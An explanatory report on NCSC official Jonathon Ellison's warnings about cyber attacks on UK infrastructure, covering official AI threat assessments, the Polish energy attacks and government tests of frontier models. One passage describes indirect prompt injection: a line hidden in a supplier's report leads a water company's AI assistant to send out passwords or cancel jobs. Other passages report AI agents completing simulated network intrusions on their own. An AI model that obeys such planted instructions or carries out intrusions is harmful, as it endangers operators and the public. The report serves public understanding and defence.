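# Jonathon Ellison's warnings on AI and cyber attacks on UK infrastructure

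## Ellison's job and how the NCSC words its warnings

Jonathon Ellison is the director for national resilience at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. "Resilience" here means the ability to keep essential services running through an attack and to recover afterwards. Since 2023 he has spoken and written publicly about cyber attacks on energy, water, health care and other services, and about what the operators of those services should do. Artificial intelligence is relevant because it can make parts of an attack quicker or cheaper. However, most of the technical case about AI comes from other NCSC officials and from assessments that the NCSC publishes under its own name.

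### Posts and remit

Public sources give few dates for Ellison's career. London Tech Week's undated speaker profile, *Jonathon Ellison OBE*, lists him as director for national resilience and future technology, and before that as interim policy director. Paul Maddinson, a career civil servant who had worked at the NCSC since it began, previously held the resilience job. Williams's New Statesman interview from spring 2022, *NCSC's Paul Maddinson*, gave his title as director of national resilience and strategy. Ellison had taken over by 2024, when the UK government press release *UK and Singapore lead international action to support ransomware victims* quoted him as "NCSC Director for National Resilience".

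It is unclear when "future technology" dropped out of his title, or whether the shorter form is just a convenience. Powerbase's *National Cyber Security Centre (United Kingdom)*, a wiki page, gives the longer title. It also names Richard Horne as chief executive, so the page appears to date from October 2024, when he started, or later. WIG's *Webinar with Jonathon Ellison OBE* (2025), the notice for an online talk, used the shorter title by December 2025. According to the notice, he sits on the NCSC's board, has a computer science degree from Lady Margaret Hall, Oxford, and received an OBE in 2022. Press reports spell his first name both Jonathon and Jonathan; he signs as Jonathon.

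Ellison's remit covers government departments, critical infrastructure and organisations of every size across the economy. According to London Tech Week, he also leads Active Cyber Defence, the NCSC's set of free protective tools, and a "Future Tech" programme on the security of underlying technology. So when he addresses "organisations", he may mean retailers as well as power companies, and only some of his warnings concern infrastructure in the strict sense.

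### What the NCSC can do, and what it can't

The NCSC opened in October 2016 and absorbed several older bodies, among them GCHQ's information security arm. Its work on infrastructure is mostly advice and help. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee in November 2023, the Cabinet Office listed technical guidance, threat intelligence, support for exercises and testing, and management of the national response when a significant incident happens. That last task is a busy one. Horne put the number of incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it at more than 200 in the year to May 2026, in a lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. (RUSI is a London defence think tank.)

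The NCSC cannot make an operator do anything. A slide from the trade body techUK, hosted by UKAuthority, describes it as "Not a regulator". Each sector has its own regulator to enforce the rules. For electricity and gas in Great Britain, Ofgem shares that role with the energy department (DESNZ) and can inspect companies, take enforcement action and impose penalties. The *Energy Sector Cyber Security Strategy* (2026), a joint plan by DESNZ, the NCSC, Ofgem and NESO, the body that runs the energy system, sets out who does what. The operators themselves, many of them private companies, are responsible for understanding their risks and paying for security.

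The regulators' powers are also limited, because their main legal tool, the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, applies only to the most critical operators. DESNZ, NCSC, Ofgem & NESO acknowledge that this leaves out much of the energy sector. Some of the companies that Ellison urges to act therefore have no cyber regulator that could compel them. For the rest, his advice gets its force through regulators who use NCSC material such as the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of outcomes for judging an operator's security.

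### Infrastructure and the machines that run it

The government counts an asset as critical national infrastructure if its loss or compromise could do major harm to the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, or could significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The definition covers compromise as well as loss because water that still flows but that nobody can trust is as much a failure as a supply that has been cut off.

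Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. At a water pumping station, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a small industrial computer called a controller compares the reading with a target and switches the pump on or off. An office laptop can download a security fix and restart overnight without disrupting anything, but the pump's controller may be twenty years old, and its maker may have stopped issuing fixes. Even if a fix exists, an engineer has to take the pump out of service, check that the new software still runs it properly, and find another way to supply the homes it serves in the meantime. Operators put such work off, often for good reasons, and try to keep the controller away from the internet instead. Remote monitoring, which saves sending someone out to read a gauge, weakens that separation.

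An intruder who reaches the controller can cause physical damage by stopping the pump, making the tank overflow, or running a motor until it burns out. An operator can restore a file from a backup in hours, but a replacement motor may take weeks to arrive.

Replacing or securing this old equipment is slow and expensive. The Cabinet Office told the committee that adding security to established, complex systems "can prove extremely challenging" and that raising resilience can take several years. This is one reason officials issue warnings well before they expect the harm to happen.

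Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, can stop a service without touching a pump or a turbine, because staff also need ordinary office systems to run it. The same evidence to Parliament cited attacks on the Irish health service and South Staffordshire Water, and noted that attackers can also get in through suppliers with weaker security.

### An attack, stage by stage

Most intrusions follow roughly the same order, and claims about AI usually concern one stage of it.

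The attacker begins with reconnaissance, gathering information about the target, such as who works there, which suppliers it uses and which of its systems face the internet. The attacker then tries to get in. One way is social engineering, which means deceiving a person, for example with an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The other is to use a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in how someone has set it up. The code that takes advantage of the flaw is called an exploit.

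A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet. Once the supplier issues a fix, the flaw counts as "known", and attackers must find systems whose owners have not installed it. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, puts the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation at days, far less than the months an operator may need to schedule work on a pump controller.

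The first computer an intruder reaches is usually of little interest, so the attacker moves through the network towards more valuable systems. This movement can go unnoticed. In 2023 the NCSC and partner agencies described Chinese state-sponsored hackers in American infrastructure networks who used the administration tools already built into those networks, which made them hard to tell apart from legitimate staff. Some intruders then keep their access for use in a later crisis.

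The effect of the attack comes last. Criminals may steal data, encrypt it, or do both to put more pressure on the victim to pay. A hostile state may copy information and leave, wipe the machines, or try to interfere with physical equipment.

According to the 2025 assessment, attackers were using AI mainly in the earlier stages, as well as to write simple malicious software and sort stolen data. An improvement at one stage does not automatically help at the others. More convincing deceptive emails help an attacker get into a water company's office network, but they don't help the attacker understand how its pumps work.

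### What "realistic possibility" means

The NCSC's formal assessments use a fixed vocabulary for probability. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK's armed forces, devised the first version in the early 2000s, and analysts across government now share an updated one called the probability yardstick. Its current probability ranges come from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for government analysts.

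| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. Defence Intelligence (2023) explained that there are gaps between the ranges because a continuous scale would also give a false impression of accuracy.

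"Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead. In everyday English it could mean anything from a small chance to an even one, but on the yardstick it means between 40% and 50%. A key judgement in the NCSC's 2025 assessment, for example, was that there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more exposed to highly skilled attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or stayed as they were. The judgement gives no probability for the case in which defences improve. It also concerns greater vulnerability to skilled attackers, not a successful attack or a power cut. A newspaper could fairly report that the NCSC thought this greater exposure nearly as likely as not if nothing changed, but not that the NCSC expected AI to bring down the grid by 2027.

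The stronger phrases in the same document mostly go with broader claims. For instance, it is "almost certain" that AI will continue to make elements of cyber intrusion more effective. The wording is stronger because this is a much safer prediction than one about critical systems in particular.

People also tend to drop probability words when they repeat a judgement. RUSI reported the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers "will likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. On the yardstick, that leaves a 25% to 45% chance that they will not. The NCSC's own press office dropped the qualifier from the headline of *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 news item, which describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

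The table's terms are less precise when negated. In 2023 the Cabinet Office wrote that the NCSC did not believe it "likely" that anyone then had both the intent and the capability to significantly disrupt infrastructure in the UK. In the table's terms, "not likely" could mean any probability from about 50% down to almost zero.

Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement separately from its likelihood. Under PHIA's scheme, confidence is high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how quickly the subject is changing. Analysts can therefore judge something "highly likely" on thin evidence that might soon be overturned. The NCSC's 2025 public assessment gives no confidence ratings, but it warns that AI's use in cyber operations is changing fast and that "Technical surprise is likely", which is a reason to treat its dates with some caution.

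### Where Ellison's own views are on record

Ellison's statements reach the public in less formal ways, through signed posts on the NCSC's website, shorter comments on LinkedIn, talks such as the WIG webinar, and quotes in government press releases. Trade journalists then report on them. In February 2026, for example, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Issues Warning Over "Severe" Cyber-Attacks Targeting Critical National Infrastructure* and Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response* were both based on a single LinkedIn post.

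A formal assessment has to meet requirements that a LinkedIn post does not. Under the Common Analytical Standards of PHIA (2025), analysts should state a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe, so that events can prove the judgement wrong. They should keep a fully referenced version for audit and explain any change from earlier judgements. They must also keep policy preferences out of the analysis.

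Ellison's job counts against that last point, because much of it is persuading people to act. In an April 2025 blog post, *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement to strengthen regulation of critical sectors*, he welcomed the government's proposals for a new cyber security law and called the plan to legislate "a landmark moment". It is proper for a senior official to support his government's bill, and as a member of the NCSC's board he presumably knows more about the threat than almost all his readers. But the post is advocacy, and its description of a growing threat is also an argument for the bill.

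In April 2026, Ellison wrote that organisations must treat severe cyber threat as "a credible and pressing risk". These adjectives convey urgency, but neither is on the probability yardstick, so readers can't tell whether he had 10% or 60% in mind.

In the news report *NCSC sounds resilience warning as cyberattacks threaten real-world disruption*, Page (2026) quoted Ellison directly on the intent and ability of attackers and on the duties of company leaders. She credited the NCSC with the passage about capable new AI models speeding up attacks and lowering the barrier to entry. The line that organisations must keep working "when – not if" an attacker gets through is Page's own.

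## 2023 to 2025: how AI was expected to help attackers

Ellison said very little in public about AI in these years. In his signed posts from 2024 and 2025, he wrote about ransomware, exposed systems and new regulation, but did not mention AI. The NCSC argued in two formal assessments that AI would help attackers, and colleagues of Ellison's made the same argument when they spoke about the assessments.

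### What Ellison warned about

Ellison told the insurance press, apparently in May 2024, that no single body could deal with the changing cyber threat and that government, insurers and others would have to build resilience together, according to The Insurer's *NCSC’s Ellison*.

In August 2024, in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0*, Ellison and Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, announced plans for a new generation of the NCSC's protective tools to counter "commodity" attacks, which are cheap and widely available. Their working hypothesis was that one of the most efficient ways to help organisations is to show them which of their systems outsiders can reach, so they can reduce the number.

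In an April 2025 post on the planned cyber security law, Ellison wrote that the NCSC was seeing "more frequent, sophisticated and intense hostile activity", and he quoted Horne on an "ever widening gap" between the threat and the country's defences. He blamed dependence on online systems, which hostile actors were exploiting to cause as much disruption as possible. He also wrote that adversaries' capabilities were growing but didn't explain why.

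The following month, after attacks on British retailers, Ellison and Whitehouse's *Incidents impacting retailers* described a shift towards "ransomware as a service", in which criminals with little technical knowledge attack companies using tools that others have built.

Three days later, on 7 May 2025, the NCSC published its second AI assessment at its CYBERUK conference. Ellison spoke to reporters there, but the remarks they published were about Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security measures. About 35,000 organisations held one. *UK Cyber Essentials Certification Numbers Falling Short* (Coker, 2025) quoted him as saying this was "nowhere near where we need to be" in a country with 5.5 million businesses. On AI, the NCSC that day quoted Paul Chichester, its director of operations, rather than Ellison.

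In October 2025 ministers and the heads of the NCSC and the National Crime Agency wrote to the chief executives of Britain's largest companies, urging them to take cyber attacks more seriously. Ellison wrote a blog post in support. GRC Solutions' *Cyber security must be a board priority*, a page from a company that sells Cyber Essentials certification, quotes him as writing "don't wait for the breach, act now" and warning that the "window for preparation is narrowing". The quoted passages do not connect the second phrase to AI, though it could be read that way. Professional Security reported that the NCSC's Annual Review that month used the same words, so they may be the agency's as much as his. In an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* (2025), Ellison talked about suppliers and again about Cyber Essentials. By then 39,790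 businesses were certified, which he said was still "not enough".

His last known appearance of the period was at the December 2025 webinar. WIG advertised it as a discussion of how different sectors could work together to withstand and recover from attacks, and its notice did not mention AI either.

This probably reflects Ellison's job rather than any doubt about his agency's view of AI. His job was to get organisations to take basic precautions, which they needed with or without AI.

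### The attack on Synnovis

Ellison cited the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which carries out blood tests for the NHS, as his example of what an attack can do to an essential service. The NCSC's 2025 Annual Review, as quoted by Professional Security, described "significant clinical healthcare disruption" across London.

Synnovis supplies test results to hospitals, which cannot do much without them. A surgeon may have to postpone an operation, for example, if nobody can confirm the patient's blood type. Ellison used the attack to show how far health services rely on online technology. Horne had made the same point in a December 2024 speech, previewed in the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, and added that cyber attacks "have human costs".

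Neither man attributed any part of the Synnovis attack to AI, and neither did the Annual Review's description of it. The attack is therefore good evidence of the harm ransomware can do to health care, but not evidence about AI.

### The January 2024 assessment

The NCSC had been writing about AI since at least 2023. In that year's Annual Review, quoted in ITPro's news report *NCSC*, it judged that AI was more likely in the short term to amplify existing threats than to create wholly new ones, but would "almost certainly sharply increase the speed and scale of attacks". ITPro's headline presented this as a forecast about critical infrastructure, although the quoted sentence is about attacks in general.

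In January 2024, the NCSC made a fuller argument in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead. Its main judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the number of cyber attacks and make them more harmful, though some attackers would benefit much more than others. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI during that time. The NCSC also expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the effect, but said more research was needed to work out how much.

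A table in the assessment compares three classes of attacker. The first is the most capable states. The second is other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups. The third is novices: less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. The NCSC estimated how much AI would improve each class's ability at five tasks, and called this improvement "uplift". The scale runs from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift", so "moderate uplift" means less than "uplift" alone.

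In reconnaissance, the two more skilled classes get moderate uplift and novices get uplift. In social engineering, which the table groups with phishing (sending deceptive messages) and password theft, the skilled classes get uplift and novices get "significant uplift (from low base)", the table's highest rating.

The pattern is less regular for tools, meaning malicious software and exploits. Novices get moderate uplift, again from a low base, while the middle group gets only minimal uplift. For the most capable states, the table lists a "realistic possibility of uplift". The NCSC thought AI could produce malicious software that evades security filters, but only if trained on good examples, and it was unsure whether even these states had enough of them.

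AI was expected to help least with lateral movement, an intruder's spread through a network after getting in. Both skilled classes of attacker would get minimal uplift and novices would get none. All three classes would get uplift in exfiltration, or stealing data, because AI can quickly summarise large amounts of material and help a thief pick out what is valuable.

These ratings are analysts' judgements, not measurements. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as public material, and it published no cases or data that would let a reader check them. The text and the table also seem to conflict on one point. According to the text, any limited uplift in developing malicious software and exploits would highly likely go to attackers who were already capable, but the table shows a greater uplift in tools for novices than for organised criminals. Perhaps the table includes novices who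 get basic tools for the first time, while the text is about more advanced work, but the NCSC doesn't explain.

### What "lowers the barrier" means

Novices gain most in phishing because AI gives them a skill they lacked. Spelling and translation mistakes often used to give deceptive emails away, but a chatbot can write a fluent one for anybody. Skilled groups could already write convincing emails, so they have less to gain. Novices don't have to build anything, since publicly available models are good enough.

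The words "from low base" change what the rating means. Suppose a novice's emails fool 1 person in 1,000 and a skilled group's fool 50. (These figures are invented; the NCSC gives none.) If AI raises the novice's figure to 5 and the group's to 60, the novice has improved fivefold and the group by only a fifth. The group still fools twelve times as many people, and it has gained ten victims per 1,000 emails, while the novice has gained four.

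The NCSC wrote that AI "lowers the barrier" for novices to gain access and gather information. It expected more stolen passwords and compromised accounts as a result. It did not claim that novices could carry out a whole attack on a power company, and its table shows AI giving them no help in moving from a stolen email account to more valuable systems.

Easier access still matters for essential services, because ransomware groups often get in through phishing. The NCSC judged it likely that criminals' use of AI to gain access would add to the ransomware threat. However, ransomware as a service had already made attacks possible for people with little skill, and the NCSC's January 2024 press release on the assessment said that most ransomware incidents result from poor basic security rather than sophisticated techniques. It would therefore be hard to tell how much AI had contributed to any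 increase in attacks.

In the same press release, James Babbage of the National Crime Agency said that AI services were "increasing the number of cyber criminals". This is a stronger claim than the assessment's, since AI could make existing novices more effective without drawing in new ones. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, was more restrained, calling the use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". She meant that it strengthened existing threats such as ransomware but did not transform the overall risk in the near term.

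### The May 2025 assessment

By May 2025 the NCSC was more concerned about software flaws than deceptive emails. It judged that the most significant development would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, meaning the use of AI to find flaws and write code that takes advantage of them.

The NCSC was almost certain that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, which would mean more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. It thought AI was also highly likely to help attackers discover zero-days, but only skilled ones who could adapt AI models or build their own.

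AI was expected to threaten infrastructure mainly by helping attackers exploit known flaws faster. The NCSC judged it highly likely that this would add to the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly where operational technology was poorly secured.

The NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks, from first access to final effect, were "unlikely" by 2027, which on the probability yardstick means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three. It expected skilled attackers to stay involved and to automate parts of the work, such as changing malicious software quickly enough to avoid detection.

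### Why a few days matter

When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. The operator then has to install the fix before somebody produces a working exploit. Attackers already needed only a few days to do this, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten that time.

An operator might install security fixes on the first of each month. If a supplier announces a flaw and releases the fix on 3 March, the operator installs it 29 days later, on 1 April. Attackers who need 20 days to produce an exploit then have 9 days to use it against this operator. If they need 5 days, they have 24, and if they need only one, they have 28.

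A supplier may announce a flaw on any day of the month, so an average is more useful than a single case. The table below gives the average number of days per flaw when an exploit exists but the operator has not installed the fix. It assumes that announcements are spread evenly over time and that a month has 30 days.

| How often the operator installs fixes | Exploit ready after 20 days | After 5 days | After 1 day |
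|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Every month | 1.7 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| Every year | 163 | 178 | 182 |

For an operator that installs updates monthly, most of the increase in exposure comes when the time attackers need to exploit a flaw falls from weeks to days, which had already happened by 2025. A further fall from five days to one adds only about a third to that operator's exposure, but increases the exposure of one that updates weekly ninefold. It makes little difference to an operator that can update its pump controllers only once a year, because they are exposed for about half the year anyway.

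This complicates the NCSC's warning about operational technology. The oldest equipment is at risk mainly because nobody can update it quickly, and developing exploits faster adds little to that risk. AI could still increase the risk by helping more attackers use old flaws or find the equipment. In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would make the search for vulnerable devices quicker and more precise.

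### The "digital divide"

AI can also help software developers and system owners find and fix flaws. But the NCSC saw only a remote chance, 5% at most, of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It concluded that there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

A large electricity company might have a security team that can use AI to check its software and install the fixes. A small supplier with one IT technician may not get through the list of problems the tool produces, even if the tool is free. The large company can't ignore the supplier's difficulties if it depends on that supplier to keep the power on, as London's hospitals depended on Synnovis.

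The prediction of a divide is fairly safe, because few technologies reach everyone within two years. The number of essential services on the wrong side of the divide matters more, and the NCSC's phrase "a large proportion" gives little idea of it.

### AI systems as targets

The 2024 assessment left out attacks on AI systems themselves. The NCSC included them in 2025 because organisations were connecting AI to their data, business systems and sometimes operational technology. It judged that these connections almost certainly gave attackers more possible ways in, particularly in critical infrastructure.

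One technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system instructions that its owner never intended. The attacker can do this indirectly, by hiding the instructions in material the system reads. For example, a water company might use an AI assistant to summarise maintenance reports and schedule repairs. An attacker could hide a line in a supplier's report telling the assistant to send out passwords or cancel a job. The harm depends on what the company allows the assistant to do. The NCSC wrote that such techniques could already give attackers a route into wider systems, but it described no case involving British infrastructure.

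The NCSC also worried that AI companies would rush out products before making them secure. Its assessment describes "a risk" that developers will put speed before security, while its press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, says they "will almost certainly" do so.

### What changed in sixteen months

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, and thought that finding flaws and writing exploits would continue to rely on human expertise. By May 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that attackers were already using AI for both of those tasks. In 2024 it had said that the time between the release of a fix and attackers exploiting the flaw was "already reducing", and in 2025 it put that time at days. Critical infrastructure was also one of the main concerns of the 2025 assessment, after the 2024 assessment had not discussed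 it.

The NCSC still expected AI to improve existing methods of attack more than to create new ones, and it still described novices as improving "from a low base". It did not update the 2024 table, so readers cannot compare the ratings for each class of attacker.

The officials' language changed more than the assessments did. In 2024, Cameron said that AI did not transform the risk in the near term. In the NCSC's May 2025 press release, Chichester said that AI "is transforming the cyber threat landscape". The assessment he was presenting partly supports this, especially on the speed of exploitation, but its forecast of "evolution and enhancement" up to 2027 is closer to Cameron's description.

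## 2026: warnings of severe attacks and the arrival of more capable models

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, published the main technical account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a month later. The team compared the attacks to arson because the attacker demanded no ransom and wanted only to destroy.

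At the farms, the attacker got in through a device that served as both a firewall and a gateway for remote staff. Its login page was accessible from the internet and required only a password. Much of the equipment behind it still had its default passwords. The attacker used them to load corrupted software onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and to delete the files on others. Grid companies lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thought the attacker could have interrupted generation too, though even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

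The large heat and power plant had shown signs of an intruder since March 2025. Someone had stolen passwords and studied the systems that control industrial equipment, although CERT Polska could not confirm that this was the same attacker as in December. On 29 December the attacker released a wiper, a program that destroys data beyond recovery. It had started running on more than 100 machines when security software detected it changing decoy files and blocked it.

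In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attacker started from a wind farm, crossed a private mobile network that the grid company used for remote equipment, and reached a controller at the plant that also had a default password. After a week of reconnaissance, the attacker stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

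The plant's managers first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the stoppage only for information. Operators elsewhere could make the same mistake. CERT Polska also believes the network misconfiguration that let the attacker reach the plant is widespread in other countries.

Officials disagree about how close Poland came to a power cut. In the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the attacks had never threatened critical infrastructure, meaning the transmission networks. But The Record, a cyber security news site, quoted a senior minister as saying that the attack came "very close" to causing a blackout. In July 2026 British ministers said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new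 sanctions* does not explain the figure. The figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant, and neither of CERT Polska's reports estimates how many people might have lost power.

The UK and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. CERT Polska had already matched the attacker's servers and routers to a group that analysts link to the same unit. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed to a different group, with moderate confidence. CERT Polska found some resemblance between the wiper and the tools of Sandworm, another Russian group, but considered it too weak to establish who was responsible.

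### One trace of AI

CERT Polska found one sign of AI, in the wiper from the manufacturing company. It said a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had "likely generated" the code that overwrites files. That code was laid out differently from the rest of the program and contained comments that made no sense. It seemed meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting everything.

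The company was an opportunistic target with no link to the energy sites. CERT Polska reported no sign of AI at the farms or at either plant, where default passwords and common hacking tools were enough. The attacker automated some of the work, such as damaging devices in the order of their network addresses, but a simple script can do that.

This does not rule out AI, because the attacker erased many logs and planning an attack with a chatbot leaves no trace on the victim's machines. The Polish case supports Ellison's warning about infrastructure, but it is not evidence for any claim about AI.

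### "Act now"

Ellison cited the attacks in his February 2026 LinkedIn post to British operators. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he wrote that the idea of hackers interrupting essential services might seem "far-fetched" but was not. He told operators to "act now" and said the NCSC had given this advice before.

He argued for preparation. Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert* quotes him as saying that the necessary measures "cannot be improvised under pressure". For example, to safely disconnect its pump controllers from outside networks during a crisis, a water company must already know which engineers and suppliers depend on the connection, and have people ready to work the pumps by hand. Neither article quotes Ellison on AI.

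He also referred operators to new NCSC guidance on "severe cyber threat". The NCSC uses this term for a period when a deliberate and highly disruptive or destructive attack on UK infrastructure has become much more likely, even if none has taken place. The attacker might aim to shut down essential operations, damage industrial equipment, or erase data so that the victim cannot recover.

Ellison did not say that Britain had reached that point. He described the guidance as measures that might be proportionate "if the cyber threat to the UK were to increase".

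### The April blog post

Ellison made a more general argument in his April 2026 post on the NCSC's website. In the passages that Page quoted, he wrote that recent incidents showed highly capable attackers "increasing both their intent and their ability" to target organisations of national economic significance.

Intent and ability both matter, because a gang may want to stop a power company without knowing how, while a hostile state may know how but see no reason to do it yet. According to the Cabinet Office, the NCSC did not think it likely in 2023 that anyone had enough of both to disrupt British infrastructure significantly. Ellison described movement away from that judgement but did not say it had been overturned.

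He then said the attackers want "real-world operational disruption". An organisation that prepares only for data theft might know how to notify its customers but not how to keep working without its computers for several weeks. His phrase "national economic significance" also covers companies outside critical infrastructure, such as Jaguar Land Rover, which reported direct costs of about £196 million from a 2025 attack (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

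Ellison concluded from this that organisations should plan for severe cyber threat, and that doing so is "a leadership responsibility". Only senior managers, not IT managers, can decide which services to keep running or whether to pay for spare equipment that may never be needed.

The advice is sound even if the trend is weaker than Ellison suggested, because operators need a recovery plan in any case. The trend itself is less well supported. The Polish case shows that one state was willing to attack energy sites, but a few prominent incidents cannot show that such attacks are becoming more common, and the quoted passages contain no figures.

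None of those passages mentions frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the time. Page credited the warnings about frontier AI to the NCSC, and they may come from another document. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (16 April 2026) links to an NCSC post about frontier AI and to a separate post by Ellison.

It is unclear whether that was the post Page reported, which she said the NCSC published on Monday 20 April. Ellison may have written two posts, or techUK may have added the link later. The link appears in an article about AI, which suggests the post was relevant to the subject, but that is not enough to attribute the NCSC's words on AI to Ellison.

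### How capable the models were

The letter in techUK's headline came from two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026). On 15 April, *AI cyber threats* warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, which had previously taken rare expertise. A week earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before.

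AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* reported that AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, were making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. One scenario was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 14 hours.

The available figures for this test are second-hand. According to *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, an online summary, AISI tested seven models from before March 2026. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 18 of the 32 steps without help, at £65 per attempt. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress.

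At that price, an attacker could make a hundred attempts for £6,500. Repeated attempts would help if the model failed at a different point each time, but not if it always got stuck on the same step. Completing 18 steps also does not mean doing 56% of the damage, because the harm in many attacks comes at the end.

The simulated network had no active defenders to watch for the intruder, change stolen passwords or disconnect machines. In Poland, security software stopped the wiper at the large plant, and staff at the smaller one got their controllers working again. A model that succeeds in the simulation might fail against defences like these. The result is more worrying for a small supplier with nobody watching its network.

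AISI also tested the models on a simulated industrial control system, which is closer to the infrastructure attacks Ellison warned about. However, the 18-step result comes from the company network and is weak evidence of whether a model could operate a turbine or a pump.

Kendall and Jarvis also cited an AISI estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from every eight. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reported a later estimate that the "time horizon" of cyber operations was doubling roughly every five months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can reliably complete by itself, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

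Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a person one hour. The table shows what a model could do a year later if the trend continued at each of these rates.

| Doubling time | Length of task after one year |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours |
| 5 months | 5.3 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours |

Both newer estimates imply much faster progress than the old one. However, they measure what models can do in tests, and the number of successful attacks may not rise at the same rate.

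Expert Insights also reported that the best models could now carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks on their own. Google had disrupted what Expert Insights called the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. That campaign is better evidence of a threat than any simulation, because it involved a real attacker. In 2025 the NCSC had expected AI to help skilled attackers discover zero-day flaws by 2027.

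### Horne's June figures

Horne, rather than Ellison, gave the NCSC's main warnings in the second half of the year. In his RUSI lecture on 17 June 2026, he said that about 75% of the 200 or more infrastructure incidents in the year to May were believed to be the work of states.

The total of 150 includes incidents at suppliers and is not a count of power cuts. Horne said that the NCSC was regularly stopping breaches "before their intent becomes clear", according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026). One of his main concerns was "prepositioning", in which a state gains access to infrastructure now so that it can cause disruption during a future conflict. His example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign in American networks.

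The figures support Ellison's claim about hostile intent, at least where states are concerned. They don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

### The forecast for 2028

Horne also presented the forecast that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. RUSI's summary called this "likely", but The Record quoted the NCSC's judgement as "highly likely", which means 80% to 90% on the probability yardstick. The Record put the words in quotation marks, so they are probably the NCSC's own, in which case RUSI's summary understates the NCSC's confidence.

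In its Annual Review, published on 3 November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 at least one ransomware attack on critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC gave the same probability that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. According to Constantin, it considered China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and "highly likely" to intend to do so.

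A single ransomware attack would fulfil the first forecast. It might stop a hospital's blood tests, or lock a water company's payroll files for a day without interrupting the water supply. "AI-powered" is also vague. It could describe a program that uses an AI model while it runs, or ordinary ransomware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. The high probability therefore applies to a wide range of events, many far less serious than a blackout.

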